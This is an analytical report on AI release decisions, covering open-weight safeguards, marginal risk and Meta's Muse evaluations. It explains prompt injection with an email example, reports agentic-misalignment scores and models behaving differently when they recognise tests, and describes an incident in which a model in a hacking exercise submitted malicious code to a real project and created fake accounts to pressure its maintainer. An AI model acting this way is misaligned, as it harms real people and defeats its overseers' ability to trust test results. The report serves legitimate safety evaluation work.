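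This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is not much training for a determined group. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two advanced AI chips. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material may be harder for attackers to get than computing power. The fairly harmless dataset and tests they based their own work on had cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding another safeguard made this harder, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training together with supplied text. This weakness may matter less than it seems, since someone who can find the right passage could often read it without the model.

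The models were small, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons rather than practical tasks. Later studies do not settle whether the results hold for larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on medical knowledge, filtering was up to ten times as robust as a leading method for making a model "unlearn" a subject. But larger models needed less retraining to recover the knowledge, relative to the computing power spent on their original training. *DETER* (2026) reports better results from combining filtering with training that suppresses the subject, again in small models and only for medicine. Such methods are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures, a problem that *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to address.

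Filtering suits biology better than other subjects because the dangerous knowledge is specialised. It is less suited to hacking, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Filtering would do even less against fraud, since a scammer mainly needs a model that can hold a friendly conversation and use ordinary software. For now, a developer can reasonably treat filtering as a way to make misuse slower and more expensive, but should still base the release decision on what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning.

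### What a release adds to the models people already have

OpenAI's comparison with other open models was an attempt to measure *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do:

marginal risk = expected harm if the model is released − expected harm if it is not.

Suppose existing open models add $80 million a year to fraud losses, and a new one would raise that to $110 million. The new model's marginal risk is $30 million a year. If the limit for each release is $100 million a year, the developer can publish the weights.

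The argument for this measure is that withholding a model prevents only the harm that people could not cause with another model. If criminals can already download something just as useful, withholding the model would prevent very little harm and deny it to everyone else. OpenAI gave the comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do so little after publishing the weights.

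Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If five companies in turn publish models that each add $30 million, annual fraud losses from open models rise from $80 million to $230 million, even though every company has stayed within its limit. OpenAI's own researchers warned that a series of open releases could reach high or critical risk without any single release causing a clear jump.

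One answer is to require a model to pass an absolute test as well. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by requiring the fine-tuned model to stay below OpenAI's High threshold, whatever competitors had published. Another is to fix the baseline, as Meta partly does by comparing outcomes with a world that has no general-purpose AI. Neither rule stops the series if other companies carry on, which is a good reason for a rule that applies to all of them.

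The result also depends on what the developer counts as already available. A closed model that people can sometimes jailbreak is a poor comparison, because its developer can fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. OpenAI used o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from closed models. This choice could make an open model look less novel than it is.

A release could also add considerable risk without raising the highest score, by making existing capabilities cheaper to use. In the hacking tests reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, with the closed Claude Opus 4.5. On the tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28 at advertised prices. Developers have had little outside research to help them estimate the risk a release adds. Most studies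 of open models did not measure this marginal risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026, according to Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score on an index of general ability. That day was 93 days earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days earlier for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model. These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap to the best existing models is probably longer.

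The gap in hacking seems to be somewhat larger. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on its *Open-weight models* page. In July, AISI had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and models, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened again. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

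The lag gives developers an early indication of what open models may soon be able to do. AISI also sees it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. Defenders may not have long. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release.

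How a company's model compares with other open models matters, as well as how it compares with closed ones. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available to download for almost four weeks. Ergo therefore added less to the general ability already available than Kimi had. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, could not have pointed to an equally strong open model, so the argument from marginal risk was weaker for its release. A proper comparison would also test for dangerous abilities, because a model with lower general ability can still be better at biology or hacking.

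### What people gain from open weights

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. A business can build on a version that its supplier cannot change or discontinue. These users have reason to want the weights because a release is permanent, which is also what makes a dangerous release so serious. Tse and colleagues note that open models also let people adapt AI to languages and professions that the large developers neglect. Open models also reduce dependence on a few powerful companies and countries.

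Publishing a model's weights also helps safety research. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, including work by AISI's staff. Outsiders can use the weights to check a developer's claims about a model, and defenders can adapt the model to look for flaws in their systems without giving the provider of a closed model access to sensitive code. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study and attack them.

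Developers also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Krywko reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines.

These benefits are substantial and probably outweigh the added risk for most models. They are a weaker argument for publishing the weights of a model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, because researchers and businesses would often get much of what they need from a less capable open model. The people harmed by the dangerous model would also have had no say in the decision to publish it.

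### Releasing the model in stages

A developer can offer the model through an app or API before taking the irreversible step of publishing its weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It opened the API on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). It published them by that date.

During the first stage, the developer can see how people use the model and whether they find abilities that its testers missed. If the API allows fine-tuning, the developer can also learn how customers' training affects the model's refusals. The developer can still add safeguards, change its plan or cancel the publication, and defenders get some time to prepare.

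Releasing a model through an API first doesn't show the developer how people will use it without monitoring. Criminals who know that the weights are coming have good reason to wait for them, so little misuse during the API stage is weak evidence that few people want to misuse the model. An ordinary API also doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with a large training budget. However long the API stage lasts, the developer needs to test this by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would.

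Moonshot's 12 days were also so short that a gang that needed a month or more to build a scam operation would not have finished before the weights came out. Announcing the date in advance made it more awkward for the company to stop if it found a problem. A developer that wants to learn from a staged release should publish the conditions for the next stage, such as a minimum period of use and a completed fine-tuning test, and leave the date open until the model has met them.

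## One model family taken through successive releases: Meta's Muse

Between April and October 2026, Meta released models from its Muse family inside an app, through an API and as downloadable weights. Some releases changed the model, some changed how people could access it, and one changed both.

| Release (2026) | How people get it | Risk before safeguards | Safeguards | Risk after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
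| Muse Spark, April | Meta AI, without tools that users connect | Chemical and biological: high. Hacking and loss of control: moderate or lower | Refusals, monitoring, action against persistent misuse | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating, June | Text chat in Meta AI | As for Muse Spark | As for Muse Spark | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July | Meta AI, and an API with tools | Chemical and biological: high. Hacking: high not ruled out. Loss of control: moderate or lower | The same kinds, adapted to the API | Moderate or lower |
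| Muse Glimmer, August | Downloadable weights | Moderate or lower | Safety training | No separate rating |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full, October | Wonder: API and coding tool. Wonder Full: coding tool only | Chemical and biological: high not ruled out | Refusal training and other protections | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Open, October | Downloadable weights | No rating in the announcement | Additional safety training | "Met the thresholds"; no rating in the announcement |

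### Muse Spark inside Meta AI

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April as the model behind Meta AI, its consumer assistant. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model's chemical and biological risk as "high" before safeguards. Meta variously wrote that the model was "likely reaching" that level, that it "meets" it, and that the company was "unable to rule out" that a public release could materially contribute to a catastrophe. The last wording is probably the most accurate, since none of the tests measured how many more attacks would succeed.

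One of Meta's two groups of tests covered scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which are useful for medicine as well as weapons. Muse Spark correctly answered 88.4% of the biology questions on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Experts scored about 60% on a subset of the questions, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026).

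The other group covered bottlenecks, the steps that tend to stop real attackers. Muse Spark scored 66.7% on bottlenecks for chemical threats, 50.0% on those for biological threats and 92.0% on carrying out an operation. Meta also tested three unnamed open models, and the best scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92.0%. Attackers may therefore already have had a model about as useful as Muse Spark. A developer who looked only at marginal risk could have used this to argue for a lower grade. Meta still chose "high", which fits its promise to compare outcomes with a world that has no general-purpose AI.

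To reduce the risk, Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to deter persistent abusers and watch for suspicious behaviour over longer periods. With these in place, the product responded safely to 98.0% of the requests in BioTIER. Outside testers found a few working jailbreaks, most of which Meta fixed before launch. Meta keeps some details of its safeguards secret so that attackers cannot use them. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can examine the refusals more easily than the monitoring, which has to catch people who get past the refusals.

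The hacking assessment followed Meta's two-stage rule. Muse Spark scored 79.0% on Cybench with ten attempts, so it must have passed the 75% trigger for harder tests in at least one category. In two of those tests, it reproduced 43.5% of the software flaws in CyberGym and completed none of the ten simulated attacks in CyScenarioBench. An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found similar limits. The model solved four of Irregular's six hardest short challenges at least once and sometimes broke into a system, but it could not reliably combine such steps into a whole attack. Meta rated the hacking risk "moderate or lower".

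### The scores against the published marks

Meta's first three Muse Spark releases compare with the pass marks in its framework as follows.

| Test | Pass mark | Muse Spark | Contemplating | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER: safe responses | At least 80% | 98.0% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| MASK: honesty under pressure | At least 40% | 89.1% | 82.5% | 95.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment: harmful actions | At most 50% | 47.7% | Not in the scorecard | 1.1% |

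The scorecards have no separate BioTIER result under attack, for which the mark is 40%.

Muse Spark passed the first two tests easily, but not every model would meet the BioTIER mark. In Meta's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.2%. Those companies' own apps might still pass, because Meta tested its own model with the product's safeguards but tested the others through their APIs.

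Agentic Misalignment was much closer, with a margin of only 2.3 points. Muse Spark took the harmful action 47.7% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the same test rose from 51.4% in April to 52.6% in July, so a difference of about a point between two runs seems normal.

Meta accepted the result because it thought Muse Spark lacked the abilities to cause a catastrophe by acting on such tendencies. The model struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing noticeably worse at its main task, and it was not good enough at AI research to speed up the field beyond Meta's ability to test it. This was a reasonable argument for releasing Muse Spark, but it would be a poor one for releasing a more capable successor with the same tendencies.

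The successor, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 1.1%. Gemini's score was stable, which suggests that the test had not become easier and that the model's behaviour had changed. It is less clear whether the model would behave as well outside a test, because Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found that the original Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined.

### Why weak results on agent attacks did not count

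Muse Spark did badly when Meta tested it as an agent. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that take several steps, it complied with 26.0% of requests, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. On AgentDojo, *prompt injections* succeeded against it 11.7% of the time, compared with 3.0% or less for the other three models.

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read. Suppose an assistant can read and send a user's email. An attacker emails the user a message with a hidden instruction to forward any password-reset codes to the attacker. If the assistant follows it, the attacker can take over the user's accounts.

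In April, people could not connect their email or other outside services to Meta AI. The hidden text might still have fooled the model, but the model could not have read the inbox or forwarded the codes. Meta therefore called these results a "forward-looking baseline, not an assessment of today's system".

The argument is partly sound, because a developer that holds every release to the standard of the riskiest possible product would block many harmless ones. But Meta wrote that the majority of the attacks needed connected tools, so some did not. For example, Meta AI could already search the web, and an attacker can hide instructions on a web page. The worst result of such an attack would usually be a misleading answer rather than a stolen account.

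That excuse no longer applied in July, when Meta gave outside developers an API with tools. Meta acknowledged that the assumption about connected tools now "applies to the current deployment setting". The new model was much harder to attack. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 0.7%, down from 11.9% for the old model in the same report. On ART, another test of prompt injection, it fell from 6.1% to 0.3%. The new model complied with only 3.4% of harmful requests on AgentHarm, but this figure is not comparable with April's 26.0% because Meta used a different selection of tasks.

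Meta does not seem to have achieved this by making the model refuse more of everything. Wrongful refusals fell from 8.0% to 4.8% on OR-Bench, a general test of harmless requests, and from 11.0% to 5.7% on harmless questions about cybersecurity.

### Contemplating: more reasoning with the same access

Meta repeated only some of its tests on Contemplating, the multi-agent chat version of Muse Spark. These tests covered the model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, its refusals, its honesty under pressure, and whether it deliberately underperformed.

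Five of the six biology and chemistry scores rose. The ProtocolQA score rose the most, from 87.3% to 93.7%, followed by the score on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, which rose from 55.7% to 60.9%. The score for troubleshooting in molecular biology fell slightly. Meta kept the "high" rating and relied on the same safeguards as before.

Those safeguards did a little worse on some tests. The share of dangerous requests that got an unsafe answer on BioTIER more than doubled, from 2.0% to 4.6%, though it stayed well within the 20% that the pass mark allows. The refusal rate for severe hacking requests fell from 99.6% to 98.7%. But Meta's automated attacker succeeded in 7.2% of its attempts to get help with cyber misuse, down from 9.0%. None of this suggests that Meta should have stopped the release, but a developer that checks only whether a model passed could miss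 a gradual decline.

Meta did not repeat the tests in which the model works as a hacking agent, because users could not connect tools. It had also tested Muse Spark with tools in April, as a worst case, and had not found high risk.

Meta also judged that Contemplating would be no better at hacking than Muse Spark on the same token budget. This argument is weaker because Contemplating is designed to use a larger budget. Meta says it needs "substantially more inference-time compute", meaning computing power used while it answers. A fair comparison would give each system the budget its users will have.

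Meta also postponed a full assessment of one of the three catastrophic outcomes that its framework lists for chemical and biological risk until a future deployment called for it. It concentrated on the two most relevant to a chat, and thought Contemplating "may show similar risks" for the third. The planned release therefore determined how much Meta tested as well as how it interpreted the results. This saves effort, provided someone keeps track of the postponed work.

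### Muse Spark 1.1: a new model and new access

In July Meta released a new model, Muse Spark 1.1, and at the same time opened access through an API. The model's single-attempt score on Cybench was 92.9%, up from 65.4%, and Meta could no longer rule out "high" hacking risk before safeguards were applied.

Meta gave the old model tools in its April hacking tests, although users of Meta AI could not do the same. Both scores therefore describe models with tools, so the higher score can't simply be attributed to the API.

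| | Chat without user-connected tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Muse Spark** | Meta's actual release in April. Hacking risk: moderate or lower | Meta's worst-case test in April. Cybench: 65.4%. High risk not reached |
| **Muse Spark 1.1** | No separate rating | Meta's API release in July. Cybench: 92.9%. High risk not ruled out |

The hacking grade stayed the same when Meta gave the old model tools, but changed when Meta kept the tools and replaced the model, so the change came from the new model. The API gave customers access to that model's hacking ability. If Meta had opened an API for the old model, the hacking grade would probably have stayed at "moderate or lower", but the weak results on prompt injection would have become a real problem.

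The two effects are somewhat connected. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes the new version as built for work as an agent, with "major gains in tool and computer use". Such a model gains more from tools than its predecessor would.

Nobody outside Meta can fill in the table's bottom-left cell, because Meta AI also gained new agent features in July. The rating would also depend on which of Meta's definitions is used. At the start of its July report, Meta defines "high risk" in terms of "model capabilities", but later it asks whether "the deployment could substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Under the first definition, Muse Spark 1.1 would probably get the same hacking grade in a plain chat as through an API, while under the second its grade in chat could be lower. The second definition is closer to the purpose of planning around a release.

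The new model had improved very little on the hardest tests. It completed 0.5% of attempts at the simulated attacks in CyScenarioBench, where the old model had completed none. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 26.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. Meta could have used these results to argue for "moderate", much as it had in April, but to its credit it chose the more cautious reading.

Meta then adapted its safeguards to the API. It trained the model to refuse a broad range of requests for help with attacks, and it monitors each user's activity over time for suspicious patterns. Before the launch, Meta offered the model to a small group of outside users. After these measures, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in all three areas.

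Customers who use the model through an API are responsible for some of the protection. Meta advises them to limit which tools the model can use and to isolate the environment it works in, but some will ignore the advice, so Meta tested agent attacks without any of these defences. The resulting rates of 0.7% on AgentDojo and 0.3% on ART apply to customers who add no protection, but not to those whose own instructions or tools make the model easier to fool.

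### When one model has two scores

The April and July reports give different results for the same Muse Spark model on some of the same tests.

| Test | Muse Spark, April report | Muse Spark, July report | Gemini 3.1 Pro, April report | Gemini 3.1 Pro, July report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT v2 (successful attacks) | 44.6% | 25.2% | 81.7% | 51.0% |
| BioDesign Tools (average score) | 46.2 | 39.2 | 59.5 | 62.4 |
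| FORTRESS (risk score under attack) | 20.3 | 20.2 | 29.8 | 29.8 |

StrongREJECT measures how often attackers get a model to break content rules. Between April and July, the rate Meta reported fell by about two-fifths for both Muse Spark and Gemini. Google might have updated Gemini, but that would not explain a similar fall for Muse Spark. Meta more likely changed the test. The April figure was for an attacker that adapts over several turns, which was one stage in a longer series of attacks. The figure in the July scorecard is labelled only as an attack success rate, so it may cover a different stage, or Meta may have changed the attacker or how it graded the answers.

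On BioDesign Tools, which tests the use of software for biological design, Muse Spark's score fell and Gemini's rose. A harder test alone would not explain both changes. Changes to the tools or instructions might have helped one model and hindered the other, and chance may account for part of the difference. FORTRESS, another test of resistance to attack, gave nearly identical results in both reports.

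Taking both numbers from July therefore gives a more accurate measure of how much Muse Spark 1.1 improved. On StrongREJECT, successful attacks fell from 25.2% to 0.5%, and using the April figure would overstate the improvement. The BioDesign score, which measures a potentially dangerous ability, rose from 39.2 to 55.2, and using the April figure would understate that increase by almost half.

Neither test has a published pass mark, so the changes to the tests did not affect whether the model passed. If Meta had set a limit of, say, 40% on StrongREJECT, Muse Spark would have failed in April and passed in July without any change to the model. A company that revises a test therefore has to revise its limit as well.

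### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta had approved the original Muse Spark only for Meta AI. Publishing a model's weights needed a separate decision, which Meta first made for a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, released in August. Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good home computer. Meta trained it partly by *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, in this case Muse Spark.

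Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces Meta's model card, a short document about how Meta built and tested the model. Glimmer was less capable than Muse Spark, so Meta did not regard it as "Frontier AI", the category its framework covers, but assessed it anyway. Meta tested Glimmer's chemical and biological ability and rated that risk "moderate or lower". It did not separately assess hacking or loss of control. It inferred the same rating for both because Muse Spark had received that rating and Glimmer was less capable.

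This inference compares the two models but ignores how each was released. Meta had rated Muse Spark for use in an app that Meta controlled, while anyone can fine-tune Glimmer. Meta's framework calls for training a model further before an open release to see how good at hacking it could become, although the framework did not cover Glimmer. Glimmer's rating is probably right, since Muse Spark had completed none of the simulated attacks, even with tools. But in general, a "moderate" rating for a model in an app is not a reason to expect the same rating for a downloadable model, even a weaker one.

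Meta also argued that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because larger open models were more capable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did beat Glimmer on all six biology and chemistry tests. This argument is about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing models already pose. Meta had not used it to lower Muse Spark's grade, even though an open model did about as well on the bottleneck tests. A company can defend measuring risk either with or without existing models as the baseline, but it should not switch between the two depending on which gives the lower risk.

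Muse Spark Open was a much more serious test of the approach. It is version 1.2 of Muse Spark (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026) and has 816 billion parameters. Meta advertises that it will run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Other companies also offer it through their own APIs. They can add filters and ban abusers, but Meta cannot make sure they do.

On 10 August, Meta promised to publish the weights within "the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was campaigning at the time for American open models to become the best in the world. Meta published the weights on 15 October, more than nine weeks after the promise. The delay may have given it time for the extra safety training. Having made the promise, Meta may also have found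 it harder to decide against publishing.

Meta's announcement leaves open whether the safeguards on Muse Spark 1.2 will hold once people download the model. Muse Spark 1.1 had a "high" chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and Meta reduced it partly by monitoring users, which it cannot do for downloaded copies of version 1.2. Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but it also released the model with support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two common methods of further training that people could use to remove its refusals.

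Perhaps Meta trained the model to be as dangerous as possible and found that its risk was still below "high", which would be a good reason to publish. Perhaps it relied on refusal training more than is justified for an open release, or the thresholds changed when Meta renamed its framework. The announcement refers readers to a model card and a later evaluation report, but gives no ratings that would distinguish these explanations. The most useful rating would be the model's risk after hostile fine-tuning.

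### Muse Wonder and the return of connected tools

Meta released its more capable Wonder models on 12 October. It made Muse Wonder available to developers through the API and to users of Muse Code, its coding tool, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). It offered Muse Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers. Requiring a subscription is a weak safeguard by itself because criminals can also buy one.

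*Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026), a summary of the model card, reports that Meta could not rule out "high" chemical and biological risk without safeguards. With safeguards, Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological misuse, hacking and loss of control. The summary mentions no "high" finding for hacking before safeguards. If Meta did rate the hacking risk before safeguards lower than it had for Muse Spark 1.1, it should explain why, because it describes the Wonder models as its most capable.

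Meta also plans to use Wonder in its personal agent, which is also called Muse. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), which the company had published in September, explains how the agent works so that users can judge how far to trust it. Such an agent may handle a person's messages, calendar and private documents. The prompt-injection results were irrelevant in April because those connections were absent. Pogorelec reports that Meta trained Wonder not to share private information without permission, and recommends that a person confirm any action that cannot be undone.

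### Pass marks that arrived with the results

Meta dated its new framework 7 April 2026, launched Muse Spark the next day and published the full report on 28 April. Outsiders therefore had at most a day to see the thresholds before the first results came out. Fortune (2026) reported the 98% refusal figure on launch day.

Meta says it tested the model before launch, with and without protections, and would then report "what we found" and "where our evaluations fell short". The dates don't contradict this, since a company may well write its rules and test its model during the same months, then publish the rules and results when they are ready.

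Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta chose the marks before it knew the scores. The suspicion that it chose them afterwards is strongest for Agentic Misalignment, where Muse Spark scored 47.7% against a limit of 50%. It is weak for the other two tests. On MASK, for example, the model scored 89.1% and would have passed a much stricter mark than 40%. The marks are only illustrative, so an Agentic Misalignment score of 52% might not have stopped the launch anyway. There is no evidence that Meta fitted the limit to the result, but Muse Spark's pass is also weak evidence that the limit constrained anyone.

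The later releases provide better evidence because Meta could no longer have moved the limits without people noticing. The limits had been public for eight weeks when Meta reported on Contemplating, and for thirteen when it reported on Muse Spark 1.1. For its next framework, Meta could avoid the problem by publishing the limits before it starts testing, or by giving a dated copy to an outside body to keep them private until launch.

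Meta has also been inconsistent about when it publishes its evidence. It promises a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" but sets no deadline. It published the full report for Muse Spark 20 days after launch and the one for Muse Spark 1.1 on launch day. For Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open, it published model cards first and promised that full reports would follow.

Publishing the report a few weeks after release is tolerable for a model in an app, because Meta can still act if a reader spots a serious gap. With Muse Spark Open, people could download the weights before they could read the full evaluation. For open releases, Meta should publish the report early enough for outsiders to respond before it releases the weights.

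## Why test results may not predict behaviour after release

Muse Spark 1.1 took far fewer harmful actions in the Agentic Misalignment test than the original Muse Spark. Meta also reported that the score on Google DeepMind's situational awareness tests, which check how well a model can reason about itself and its surroundings, rose from 29.3 to 55.1 between the two releases. The new model may behave better, or it may be better at noticing when it is being tested.

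Forecasts based on tests can fail for other reasons. A model that answers questions about laboratory work very well may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. People may also ask the released model for things no tester asked for, or connect it to tools it didn't have during testing.

### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that somebody is probably testing it. If the model then behaves more carefully, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

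After Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests unusually often, Meta checked whether this had affected its own results. It found evidence of changed behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision.

Meta used an automated classifier to check Muse Spark's written reasoning in a set of alignment tests for signs that it suspected a test. On average, the classifier found some suspicion in 10.9% of samples and certainty in 0.7%. The rate of suspicion was 17.6% on published tests but only 1.0% on internal tests that Meta had never discussed publicly. The model's training data may have included information about the published tests, or Meta's own scenarios may have been more realistic. Either way, developers have a good reason to keep some tests private.

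Meta then compared the runs in which the model voiced suspicion with the runs in which it did not. The three tests with a clear difference were these:

| Test | What the score measures | Suspicious runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Declining to answer when the question lacks the necessary information (higher is better) | 82% | 57% |
| CharXiv Missing Images | Inventing details of an image that is not there (lower is better) | 14% | 32% |
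| IHEval | Obeying the higher-ranking of two conflicting instructions (higher is better) | 87% | 82% |

The model did better on all three when it suspected a test, but the suspicion may not have caused the improvement. In one AbstentionBench run, the model reasoned that it could not judge people from their names alone and that the question was "a test for stereotyping". A crude trick question is easy to recognise as a test and easy to answer correctly. The runs in which the model suspected a test may therefore have contained more easy questions. Meta warns that such confounding factors could explain its results.

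They could also hide a real effect, and some comparisons were too small to detect one. In a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Muse Spark voiced suspicion in only 3 of 1,319 runs. It was sycophantic in all three, compared with 58% of the others, but three runs are too few to conclude much from. Meta also acknowledges that a model may act on its awareness without mentioning it.

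Even a large effect on behaviour changes the overall test score little if the model rarely recognises tests. Suppose suspicion caused the whole 25-point difference on AbstentionBench. Muse Spark was suspicious in about 8.5% of those runs, so suspicion would have raised its overall score from 57% to about 59%. Another model might have the same scores with and without suspicion but suspect a test 96% of the time. It would score 81% in testing and, if it had no such suspicions in ordinary use, 57% after release.

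AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. However, considering this possibility may not have changed how the model behaved.

Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge decided whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of which way the awareness pushed the model, or how far. The criticism is fair, since a model that drops a harmful plan because it suspects a test is far more worrying than one that mentions its suspicion and carries on.

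### The comparison that would show an effect

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, testers could write two versions of the same task. One might have an obviously fictional company and a neat, exam-like layout, while the other has ordinary names and the clutter of a real office. Testers would assign runs to each version at random, confirm that the model recognises the artificial version as a test more often, and compare how often it does something harmful in each.

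Suppose the model takes a harmful action in 10 of 1,000 runs of the artificial version and 60 of 1,000 runs of the realistic one. In that case, the model probably behaves better when it recognises a test, and the developer should base its forecast on the 6% rate or a higher one. If the rate is about 1% in both versions, the developer has some evidence that the model behaves consistently. Both versions use the same task, so a difference in difficulty is less likely to explain the result than it was in Meta's comparison.

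This comparison works only if testers can write a version of the test that the model usually believes is real. If the model suspects a test in 95% of artificial runs and 90% of realistic ones, the two groups are nearly the same, and even a large effect of suspicion on behaviour would be hard to detect.

Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026).

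*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the model in simulated copies of the exercise. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The study found similar results in models from other companies.

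A developer shouldn't dismiss harmful behaviour in a test just because the model assumed the people involved weren't real, since it could wrongly assume the same when working on a customer's systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure.

Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret when the model may know it is being tested. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because of uncertainty after incidents in hacking tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges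 that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

Awareness of being tested probably affects Meta's capability scores less than its scores for honesty or harmful actions, since Muse Spark almost never voiced such awareness during the dangerous-capability tests. Meta also found too little evidence to conclude that the model deliberately underperformed on these tests, but it concedes that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out for a sufficiently sophisticated model.

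### Whether a good score means real help

Most of the biology tests behind Meta's "high" rating measure what a model can do on a computer, but a threat scenario also requires a person who can carry out the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory.

Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

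The participants attempted five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing virus particles and measuring RNA. The main outcome measure was the share of participants who completed the middle three tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Share who completed the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
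|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

AI access made no significant difference to completion, apparently in part because beginners could not tell when a model was wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The forecasters had been wrong about both the difficulty of the work and the benefit of AI.

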